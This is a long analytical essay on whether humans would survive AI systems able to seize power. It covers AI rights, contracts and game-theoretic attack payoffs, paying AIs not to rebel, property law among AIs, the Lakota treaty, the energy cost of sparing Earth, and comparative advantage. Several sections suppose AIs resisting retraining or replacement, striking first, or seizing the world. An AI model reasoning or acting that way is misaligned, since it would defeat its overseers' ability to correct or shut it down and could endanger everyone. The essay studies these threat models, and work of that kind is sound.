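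Degroot writes mainly about moral standing, asking what people owe to machines whose exploitation may come to resemble colonialism. The hopeful predictions about living with AIs rest instead on legal rights, and in most of them humans and AIs have unequal power. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein set consciousness aside because nobody knows how to test for it, and look only at how AIs with their own goals would behave. They propose that capable AIs, like companies, have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. They take no firm view on votes for AIs, but think that rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying would make humans less safe.

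Such rights need not stop people from controlling an AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that legal personhood would not entitle an AI to move around freely, and that people could take it offline temporarily without permanently harming it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) finds nothing in existing law that prevents people from switching off an AI that has rights, provided they follow a fair procedure. But both papers assume that humans still run the courts and are able to switch the AI off.

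### Why each side might strike first

Under today's law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to retrain it or replace it with a more obedient model. Either would make the AI less likely to achieve its current goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the army would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. A limited attack would invite reprisals, so whichever side attacked would try to win permanently.

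Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, AIs and humans. They invented the numbers below, which matter only for how they compare with each other.

| What happens | Under today's law | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | AIs 5,000; humans 0 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| Only the humans attack | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 0; humans 5,000 |
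| Neither attacks | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 | Over 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

Under today's law, if humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AIs get more by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both kept the peace.

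Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because an AI that expects people to delete it has nothing to lose. Forbidding people to delete AIs might help a little. In one version of the model, such a law gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and leaves the humans who exploit it with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999, but they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. Oddly, kindness would also make the arrangement less safe, because an AI that people stopped exploiting would do best to attack them.

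### What trade changes

A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because if the AIs broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein put their hopes in ordinary business instead. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own projects. If either side cheated on such a deal, the courts would still exist to enforce it.

Each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, so both gain. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each party. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. This changes only the last row of the table, but it means treachery no longer yields more than peace.

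As the first row shows, AIs that expect humans to attack still do better by attacking, so each side needs some assurance that the other won't. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help provide it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, peace and war are both stable when an AI gains more from peace than from confrontation, and otherwise only war is stable.

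The calculation leaves out the possibility that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties valued later gains less than immediate ones, they would generally need more trades. With these numbers, that works only if the chance of each trade being the last is below about 0.06%. If the chance were one in a thousand, the parties could expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in all, and an attack worth 5,000 would again look better. More valuable trades would allow a bigger risk, but humans would have to keep offering something that valuable.

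A known end date for trade would be worse still. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the peace they describe depends on nobody knowing which trade will be the last. If both sides could see that AIs would stop needing humans in 2045, the AIs would plan to attack then. Humans would then have a reason to attack in 2044, and the AIs, foreseeing that, would have a reason to attack even earlier.

The evidence that trade brings peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that finds less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but Muslim merchants in India's medieval ports had overseas connections that their Hindu neighbours could neither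 copy nor seize. Humans would need something an AI couldn't easily copy, and the findings don't show whether human labour would qualify or earn people enough to live on.

Salib and Goldstein also assume that neither side is sure to win a war. In another of their examples, war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40% from fighting, which leaves 20% to share if they make peace. But an AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% could expect 98%, so humans could bargain for 2% at most. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would not save humans from an AI strong enough to win with almost no losses.

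They suggest that humans keep war damaging for AIs, for instance with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which AIs need far more than people do. But an AI that had already taken over would presumably have dismantled any such system.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

In an interview recorded in February 2026 with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed making deals with AIs that might attempt a takeover but could easily fail. He thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because most people there have comfortable lives to lose. An AI with an income and decent treatment might be similarly reluctant to risk a takeover attempt. People could also pay it for work it would otherwise be unwilling to do, or for evidence that other AIs are misaligned. They might offer it a million dollars to prove that it is misaligned itself.

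How much people would have to offer an AI not to seize power depends on its attitude to risk. If it valued every dollar equally, it would be indifferent between a certain million and an even chance of two million. MacAskill puts the value of the world economy at roughly a quadrillion dollars. If such an AI had an even chance of seizing all of it, people would have to offer more than $500 trillion, about four times what the world produces in a year. He therefore wants developers to train AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed sum to a gamble on a vast one.

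Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of its wealth is worth the same to an AI, and that a failed takeover would leave it with a million dollars. With an even chance of success, it would accept anything over about $32 billion instead of attempting a takeover. With a 99.99% chance, it would want about 99.8% of everything. Risk aversion could therefore make an early AI much easier to satisfy, but it hardly restrains one that is nearly certain to win, and MacAskill says he isn't talking about a godlike superintelligence. Developers would also have to make an AI risk-averse after failing to give it the goals they wanted.

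An AI would have good reasons to doubt that people would pay. It can't sue them, and it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. MacAskill imagines it wondering whether its makers have already run the same experiment 10,000 times to see whether it would confess. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that AIs today have no recourse when humans break a bargain, and no reason to think that humans care about their welfare. MacAskill thinks people can largely overcome these problems. They would have to start early and pay reliably, because an AI that had seen its makers cheat its predecessors would have little reason to trust them.

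### "We don't trade with ants"

The most valuable thing ants could offer us is their labour, and we can't get that by force. This weakens a common argument for doubting that a superintelligence would bargain with us, which is that we don't trade with ants because they are so much weaker that we can simply take whatever they have. A colony could pick crumbs off the floor of a small café, find a leak inside a wall, or carry glue into a crack too narrow for a brush. A million ants eat around two kilograms of food a day, so they could probably clean the café for about $5 worth of sugar, while a human cleaner charges several times as much for an hour.

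The main reason we don't hire ants is that we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They may also be unable to remember a bargain long enough to keep it. Neither problem would arise between humans and an AI, which could explain its terms in any language. Even people with no skills the AI wanted could agree to move out of its way, which might be less trouble for it than removing them.

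This answers the saying well, but it shows only that our inability to communicate with ants is one obstacle to trade. An engineer who could talk to ants might still prefer to build a robot ant that needed no sugar. People communicate with sheepdogs well enough to work with them all day, yet they own the dogs rather than employ them.

An offer to spare people if they move is closer to a threat than a bargain. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could threaten AIs in the same way if the law let anyone destroy AIs at will, so they would let AIs sue for harm as well as make contracts. After a takeover, humans would need that protection, and only AIs could enforce it.

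### A law that AIs need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs might enforce laws that protect humans' property because they would need the same laws among themselves. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care more about whether the locals respect other people's property than about whether the locals share their values. Hanson expects that if the robots applied the same law to humans as to one another, our "retirement income" would buy us a comfortable but not central place in their world.

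Hanson's argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, doesn't require human labour to stay valuable, because people would live on what they own. He argues that because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, modest savings today could keep many of our descendants alive if their property rights were secure. But many people have no savings. The poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth and would have to rely on the generosity of other people or of the AIs.

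A reader of Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* objected that property is only a social convention. Money is also a convention, and it has outlasted many governments. A convention can be very hard to abandon when everyone depends on it, so the important question is whether AIs would depend on property in a way that covered humans.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the premise that a powerful AI would take someone's property if its value, minus whatever the AI lost by taking it, was more than the value of anything the owner might produce with it. If the effort involved were the only deterrent, humans would soon lose everything. Hanson's argument therefore also requires that taking property would alarm other AIs. If the strong could seize the property of anyone too weak to defend it, the weakest AIs would have reason to think they were next. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that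 AIs should own their weights and the computers they run on, and likewise argues that this would protect them from each other as well as from humans.

Excluding one group from the law can harm others. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal around 1600, where the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of practising Judaism in secret. Foreigners could not recover loans they had made to merchants who were then imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese at all. AIs with investments in human firms would have a similar reason to object if other AIs seized those firms. But the Inquisition continued even though it was ruining Portugal's trade.

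AIs could also deny property rights to humans alone, which no AI would mistake for a threat to itself. A farmer can destroy a beaver's dam without making his neighbours worry about their barns, because everyone knows that beavers don't own land. But humans would start out owning nearly everything, and cancelling existing rights is more disruptive than never granting them. This would protect people best at the beginning, when their property was closely tied to everyone else's, and less as AIs came to do nearly all their business with one another.

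AIs might not need formal law. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that reputation could do much of what contracts do, since it keeps most companies honest. Salib agreed that reputation does a lot, but said that on its own it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, while strangers need courts. A handful of very powerful AIs would be such a community. They could rely on their knowledge of one another and have no courts for humans to use. An AI that cheated humans might keep its reputation for dealing fairly with other AIs, because they might not see the cheating as a sign of how it would treat them.

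### The Fort Laramie treaty

The history of the Lakota, the western Sioux, shows what can happen to a treaty when one side becomes much stronger. In the 1860s they fought the United States over a road through their hunting grounds, and they were winning. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the government agreed to abandon its forts along the road. It also set aside all of what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. Nobody could take any of this land unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed in writing.

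In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. The government tried to buy the hills, the Lakota refused to sell, and the army stopped keeping miners out. War followed in 1876, and the Lakota and their allies destroyed much of a cavalry regiment at the Little Bighorn. Congress then cut off the Lakota's food rations until they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed an agreement to do so, and Congress took the land in 1877, nine years after the 1868 treaty.

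The government had made the treaty when fighting was expensive and the land seemed worth little. Within a decade the land was worth far more, and the Lakota had come to depend on government food because the bison were disappearing. Salib and Goldstein's model would predict much the same. A contract between humans and an AI that was still growing stronger would come under similar strain more quickly.

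The case also raises a problem for Hanson's argument, because Americans kept strict property law among themselves but did not extend it to the Lakota. The miners registered their claims, bought and sold them, and took each other to court over them, on land their government had just taken in breach of its own treaty. The Sioux could not sue the government over the treaty until Congress passed a special act in 1920.

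But in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had taken the Black Hills from the Sioux without fair payment. It upheld an award of about $17 million for the land, plus interest, for a total of more than $100 million. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back, and the fund has since grown to well over a billion dollars. So rules that a powerful society keeps for its own purposes can end up helping people it once excluded. But the ruling came 103 years after the land was taken, and it depended on lawyers and judges who thought the Sioux had been wronged. If AIs were indifferent to humans, there might never be such lawyers or judges among them.

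### Instead of a takeover, or after one

Most of these proposals are ways to avoid a takeover. Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires AIs that could still lose a war, and MacAskill's requires AIs that would rather have a safe income than gamble on a takeover. If the proposals worked, AIs might become very rich by honest means. Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI could use its earnings to become too powerful to need peace, so they would attach duties to its rights. It could not buy weapons, it could improve its own abilities only under human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computers.

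By Redwood Research's definition, AIs that came to own most of the world this way would not have taken it over. Humans might then own a small share and live well on it, although Pettit would say they were still dominated if the AIs could take that share away at will.

Legal equality after a takeover is much harder to imagine, because the AIs would have just broken the law on a larger scale than anyone in history. Conquerors sometimes respect property. When Britain conquered Quebec, it let the French settlers keep their farms and later restored their civil law. It did so because it needed a quiet colony and had few people of its own there, whereas AIs with enough robots would not need human cooperation.

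AIs would still have Hanson's reason to share a law if there were several of them with conflicting aims. But Salib and Goldstein think the first AI to match human abilities may in effect be a single actor, since millions of copies with identical goals could coordinate, and its success might discourage investment in rivals. A single AI ruler would have no other AIs to share a law with. Several rivals might need courts, but they might also fight the kind of war Christiano fears. Legal equality would therefore require AIs that disagree enough to need a law, obey it anyway, and let it keep protecting human owners.

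## Left alone: what it would cost an AI to spare the Earth

AIs could leave humans alone even if they didn't like them, employ them or live under the same laws. They would only need a better place to go, and most of the solar system suits machines better than the Earth does.

### Why an AI might simply move out

Nearly all the energy and matter that an AI could use lies off the Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would realise this, as people did long ago, and pointed out that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) predicted that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". The contributor saw no reason for violence between humans and AIs, since people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs would have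 the whole universe to expand into.

Some companies already want to put data centres in orbit. Fortune (2026) reported Musk's prediction that within three years space would be the cheapest place to put AI, because solar panels work five times as well there and nobody has to find land or wait for permits. Musk sells rocket launches, so his timeline deserves some scepticism.

*The Limits to AIs*, an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi and the chatbot Claude, argues that AIs might avoid conflict with humans by moving to space. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled organisms in one flask with the same food, and one of them died out. Bardi thinks humans and AIs are competing in a similar way while both want sunny land, humans for crops and AIs for solar panels. But grass survives competition with taller trees because it can grow above the treeline, where trees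 can't. He expects AIs to have their own territory in space, where a solar panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre day and night, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground.

Bardi also expects AIs to get many of their minerals from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, because the Earth's stronger gravity makes it a worse source of materials for building in space. It takes about 63 megajoules for a kilogram to escape the Earth's gravity and about 3 to escape the Moon's.

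In the future Bardi describes, people keep the temperate and polar regions, but previous generations and the AIs have dug up most of the accessible metal. He expects a smaller population that uses simpler technology and recycles the ruins of our cities.

World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that finds humans tiresome and withdraws into a virtual universe. This might still harm humans, because a virtual universe runs on real computers, and a very large one would need a lot of electricity. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own desires might make itself content and stop wanting more, which he calls a "bliss point". But an AI that wanted galaxies would probably refuse to rewrite itself that way, because it would then get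 fewer galaxies.

### Yudkowsky's $77

In MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would leave the Earth alone because space is so big. He starts with the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth.

The Sun shines equally in every direction, so at the Earth's distance, d, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. The Earth's share is therefore:

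πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is 4.1 × 10¹³ divided by 9 × 10²², or roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion.

If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would give up about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who wants it.

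One objection is that very rich people do give money away. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault may do a lot of good, and says that he could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted one. But being able to afford a gift doesn't give him a reason to make it. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion payments, far fewer than the number of possible things to spend $77 on.

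The comparison is a little unfair because Arnault has to refuse such requests routinely. Eight billion people could each ask him for $77, and paying them all would take more than three times his fortune. An AI has only one planet of origin, so it could spare the Earth without having to do the same for billions of other planets. That removes one reason to refuse, but an AI that didn't care about the Earth would still have no reason to spare it.

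The $77 is also a minimum, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth and its light comes from the whole disc. Collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to leave an opening about 430,000 kilometres in radius for the whole Sun to be visible from the Earth. The opening would let out one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune, and nearly all of that light would miss the Earth. An AI could catch the stray light with more collectors further out. It would also have to point the waste heat from its machines away from us.

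### From uploads to a whole planet

An AI could keep humans alive without keeping the Earth as it is. At 100 watts each, all human bodies together need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

People in a shelter would need much more power than that, because growing food wastes most of the light and the shelter also needs air and heat. The figure in the table is 100 kilowatts each, about forty times what the average person uses today. The assumed figure for uploads is 20 watts, which is what a brain uses, but nobody has shown that a computer could run a human mind on so little power.

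| What the AI keeps | Power needed | Share of the Sun's output, in parts per trillion | Equivalent on a $170 billion fortune | Greenblatt's rough guess at the total cost, in parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as an upload | 160 gigawatts | 0.0004 | Less than a hundredth of a cent | About 1, perhaps less |
| Human bodies, counting only the energy in their food | 800 gigawatts | 0.002 | Less than a tenth of a cent | No separate guess |
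| Human bodies in shelters | 800 terawatts | 2 | 36 cents | More than uploads, less than the whole Earth |
| The whole Earth, kept habitable | 174,000 terawatts | 450 | $77 | Less than 1,000 |

The guesses in the last column come from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths after a takeover. They are shares of everything the AIs could eventually obtain, and they include what the AIs would lose by delaying their expansion. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing humans, which is the same range as Greenblatt's guesses.

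Uploads and shelters take fewer resources because they preserve less. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very weak wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and put people in a shelter or scan their brains. For people to go on living in the same towns, among trees, the AI would have to be willing to use at least two hundred times as much power as the shelters need.

An AI might also want the Earth as building material. The Sun contains 99.8% of the solar system's mass, according to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. The Earth contains about one part in 330,000, which is thousands of times its share of the Sun's light. It also makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that could not yet extract material from the Sun or the giant planets might be reluctant to spare it.

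An AI would not need the Earth to collect the Sun's energy. A complete shell of collectors around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have an area of about 4 × 10²² square metres. If the collectors weighed a kilogram per square metre, about a tenth as much as rooftop panels, Mercury alone would have nearly eight times the necessary mass.

### What it costs to wait

Greenblatt thinks an AI that spared humans would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Lighting the Earth takes a small part of the output of one star, and the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that spread through the whole galaxy would give up less than one part in 10²⁰ of its energy. A delay would postpone everything the AI planned to do, including its expansion to other galaxies.

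Sparing the Earth would slow the AI down, because an industry that starts here would have to move elsewhere before it ruined the planet. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Factories that released heat equal to 1% of that sunlight, sixty times the power people use now, would warm the planet by about two-thirds of a degree. Ten times as much heat would warm it by about six degrees. An industry that doubled every month would grow tenfold in just over three months. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the sunlight would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but they take land from plants.

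An AI that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would therefore have to start growing its industry in space earlier, with fewer factories. If it started there with an eighth of the factories it could otherwise have had, it would be three doublings behind. That is a delay of three months if its industry doubles every month, or three days if it doubles every day.

Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Christiano's guess is also closer to a month than a year. He says the delay would be hours or days if AI advanced as fast as MIRI expects, which he finds implausible. So people who expect the most explosive growth should also expect a lone AI to lose the least by waiting.

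As Soares says, the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the AI would lose about three parts in 16 billion of the reachable galaxies for each year it waited, or about one in five billion. If it waited a month, it would lose about 16 parts in a trillion, equivalent to $2.70 of Arnault's fortune.

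### An impatient AI

This calculation assumes that the AI cares as much about a galaxy it reaches in a billion years as about one it could have today. Suppose instead that anything it gets is worth about 1% less to it for each year it has to wait. A one-month delay would then reduce the value of all its plans by about a twelfth of 1%, or 0.083%.

That is one part in 1,200, about 50 million times what the patient AI loses. For Arnault, the equivalent bill would rise from $2.70 to $141 million, which he could still afford but would need a good reason to pay.

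A discount rate of 1% is low by human standards, but a much lower one would still matter. Greenblatt thinks a very weak motive to spare humans might not be enough if the AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of just 0.0012% a year would make that loss one part in a million.

An AI might also act impatiently because it thought its position was insecure. If it expected a 1% chance each year that a rival would destroy it, it would discount later gains in much the same way, even if it had no preference for getting things early. It might consider the risk particularly high just after a takeover, when humans or other AIs could still recover some of their power.

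However, an AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would care very little about distant galaxies. It would value anything it got in a thousand years at about a twenty-thousandth of the same thing today, and light takes far longer than that to cross the Milky Way. It would mainly want what it could get near the Sun within a few centuries. Impatient AIs also have less to gain from a takeover, so the AIs most likely to attempt one may be the patient ones, which would lose very little by sparing humans.

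### AIs in a race

Losing a month could also put an AI far behind its rivals. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build. He finds that the system could double in size within weeks. This is the only public analysis of its kind that Epoch AI knows of, so the growth rate is far from certain.

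Suppose two AIs of equal size each doubled their industry every two weeks, and one paused for four weeks to protect the Earth's climate. The other would become four times as large, leaving the one that paused with a fifth of their combined industry instead of half. If the shares stayed that way, it would have given up 60% of its prospects. If both had paused, each would have lost only the 16 or so parts in a trillion that everyone loses from a month's delay.

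The AIs could solve this problem by agreeing to wait. An AI that wanted to protect humans could pay the others to join in, and patient ones would not need much, because they would lose little if everybody waited. Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, since a factory complex hot enough to threaten the climate would be visible from orbit. But an AI that cheated would double in size after two weeks of undetected growth, so AIs that were close to war might not risk waiting.

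Even an AI in a race might have enough energy to spare for human shelters. If its industry used as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, shelters for everyone would take less than 1% of that power. But building them for eight billion people would be a serious distraction from the race, so the AI might build enough for only a few thousand.

### While the Earth is all there is

Right after a takeover, an AI would have the Earth but not yet the Sun or the rest of the galaxy, and humans would be using a large part of what it wanted on Earth. Farms and pastures take up nearly half of the world's habitable land. The energy in people's food equals about 4% of all the energy humanity uses.

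An AI could know that space holds more resources than Earth and still take what was nearby. People have long known that the asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, but they still mine metal in Australia because nobody can yet bring it back from the asteroids at a reasonable price.

Bardi's treeline might give people some protection even on the ground. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people, because it is cloudy, wet or far from the equator. The best places for panels are deserts, where few people live. Panels on about a twentieth of the Sahara would supply as much power as humanity now uses, assuming an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and an efficiency of 20%.

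But fast growth would soon fill the deserts. Solar panels over the entire Sahara would supply about 18 times the energy humanity uses now, and an industry that started at today's level and doubled every month would need more than that after a little over four months. Unless the AI was already expanding in space by then, it would have to slow down or start building on farmland.

This is also the period when an AI might still need human workers. The most dangerous time for humans could therefore come after robots can replace them but before most of the AI's industry is in space. If robots took decades to become good enough, as Lee expects, the AI might have moved much of its industry into orbit by then, and this dangerous time could be short or never come. If AI became self-sufficient within a few years, it might stop needing people while nearly everything it used was still on Earth.

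Smith proposes speeding up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources, and mentions plans for orbital data centres. Faster development could shorten the gap, and the data centres might be worth building anyway. It would help most if industry in space could make its own panels and chips, because data centres that depended on factories on the ground would move only part of the demand off Earth.

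### What a low price proves

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that leaving humans alone "wouldn't be that expensive" for an AI, but add that it would still take some resources. Greenblatt, who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do, accepts that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would let everyone die, probably as a by-product of its expansion.

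Space is so large that an AI could spare the Earth and still have almost everything it wanted. But an AI that cared nothing for humans would do slightly better by using the Earth, and that slight advantage would be enough if it had no reason to spare the planet. Similarly, hardly any builders move an ants' nest before pouring concrete over it, even though moving it would cost less than lunch.

Greenblatt mentions another way humans might die even though saving them would take few resources. People and organisations are bad at acting on wishes that are very weak and unrelated to their other work, because somebody has to remember them and find the time. An AI with a slight wish to spare humans might likewise never get around to it. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, since an AI in charge of a massive industrial expansion might be better placed to look after small matters. It could, for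 example, give the job to one of its millions of copies.

The less an AI would lose by sparing the Earth, the weaker its wish to spare humans could be and still save them. A patient AI with no rivals would only need to value the Earth at a billionth of everything else. If sparing the Earth delayed it by a month, an AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would need to value the Earth at about a thousandth of everything else. An AI in a race with rivals might decide that waiting was too risky, even if it was quite fond of humans.

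## Would trade keep humans alive? Comparative advantage and its limits

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still let them live if it gained from trading with them. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Optimists about AI often apply his result to humans and machines.

The result depends on comparative advantage. One side has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other things to make it than the other side would. Econlib gives the example of a weaver's apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master could wind bobbins faster than the apprentice, but winding took him away from the loom, so the apprentice wound the bobbins.

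In this invented example, a human can make 1 widget or type 4 letters in a day. An AI unit, meaning one copy of an AI with the hardware it runs on, can make 100 widgets, type 100 letters or divide its day between the two. For each letter typed, the AI gives up making one widget, while the human gives up only a quarter of a widget. Suppose the AI needs 4 letters a day and agrees to give the human half a widget for each.

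| What happens | The human ends the day with | The AI ends the day with |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 widget | 96 widgets and 4 letters |
| Trade | 2 widgets | 98 widgets and 4 letters |
| The AI takes the energy that feeds the human | Nothing, and soon starves | 296 widgets and 4 letters |

Trade doubles the human's income and gives the AI 2 more widgets a day. But the last row assumes that the energy used to feed the human could run two more AI units. If the AI takes that energy, it gets 200 more widgets a day, a hundred times what it gains from trade. The AI would do better by trading only if the energy needed to feed the human could run less than a fiftieth of an AI unit.

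Two units is a reasonable assumption. Crops store very little of the sunlight that reaches them, so solar panels on the smallest field that could feed one person would generate about 2,000 watts, enough to run two of today's most powerful AI chips. The world's actual farms and pastures cover far more land, about 0.6 hectares per person, and panels on that much land could run a hundred chips or more.

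Ricardo was right that both sides do better with trade than without it, but he did not compare trade with robbery. His result also doesn't show whether the weaker side will earn a subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a person can live. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky traces the mistake of expecting trade to keep humans alive to a hidden assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist whether or not anyone feeds them. He compares paying an AI for sunlight to selling Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Arnault might want the biscuit, and might even think it worth $77, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

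The Lakota sold bison robes to American traders for decades before the Treaty of Fort Laramie. Both sides profited from the trade, but the United States still took the Black Hills.

### Machines that compete for food

Ricardo himself did not think workers were safe from machines. In a chapter added to his book in 1821, he imagines an employer who moves half his workers from producing food and other necessities to building a machine. The employer's profit stays at £2,000, but the value of the goods his business produces falls from £15,000 to £7,500. Fewer goods can support fewer workers, so "population will become redundant", and the labouring classes will be in distress.

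The economist Nassau Senior thought Ricardo's example was wrong, but in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, delivered in 1830, he allowed another exception, for machines that consume more of what labourers would have eaten than they produce. He said this applied only to horses and working cattle, which he called "animated machines".

That was reasonable in 1830, when steam engines burned coal, which people don't eat. A data centre powered by solar panels on former wheat fields would be another case of Senior's exception, because it would use the land and sunlight needed to grow wheat. The worked example depends on the same competition for resources, since the AI can use what a human needs to live to make more AI.

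### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

The last row of the table assumes that energy is all an AI needs to run more copies of itself. It also needs chips, which might be much harder to get. Noah Smith's essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026, makes the best case for optimism on this point. Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but he thinks people could still have plenty of well-paid work because there will never be enough computing power to do everything.

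In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the AI could produce $2,000 by using the same computing power to design electrical equipment. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000, and the human has to find other work, which is probably worth less than $200. So the human keeps the job, although the AI is five times as good at it.

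Many people tell Smith that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, which creates more valuable things for AI to do, so using AI for an ordinary appointment always means giving up a more valuable use. He also expects people's pay to rise. If AI made the economy grow by 10 or 20% a year, the rich would soon readily pay $300 for a haircut.

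Smith says this is possible but not certain. It works only if AI is limited by something humans don't need, such as computing power. People do need energy, so if energy were the only limit on AI, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. As precedents, he cites the large farms that take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves households short, and the growing of cash crops in India, which historians think worsened a famine there in the late nineteenth century.

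In the repost, Smith therefore asks for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that humans need. He thinks most governments would pass such laws before they let their people starve, but after a takeover human governments could not pass them. He also says that he assumes humans own the AI and receive its profits, and that this could change. His argument gives good reason to expect that people will have work in a world they still govern, but much less reassurance about life under an AI that has seized power.

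### Why copying brings down the price

Even in a world that people govern, Smith's argument works only if chips stay scarce. As long as an AI worker earns more than it costs to build and run, owners will keep adding more of them, until the price of an AI worker's time falls to roughly that cost.

Suppose each AI worker needs one chip, which costs $30,000 and lasts four years. The chip costs 86 cents an hour, and electricity might add 10 cents. If companies could make as many chips as they liked, competition would push the price of an AI worker towards a dollar an hour. A human doctor who did a fifth as much work could then earn no more than about 20 cents an hour. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in something, but wouldn't earn enough to buy sufficient food.

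Smith is right that an AI's time would never be free. But demand keeps a price high only while supply can't grow to meet it. Shirts are cheap, even though rich people want many of them, because factories can always make more.

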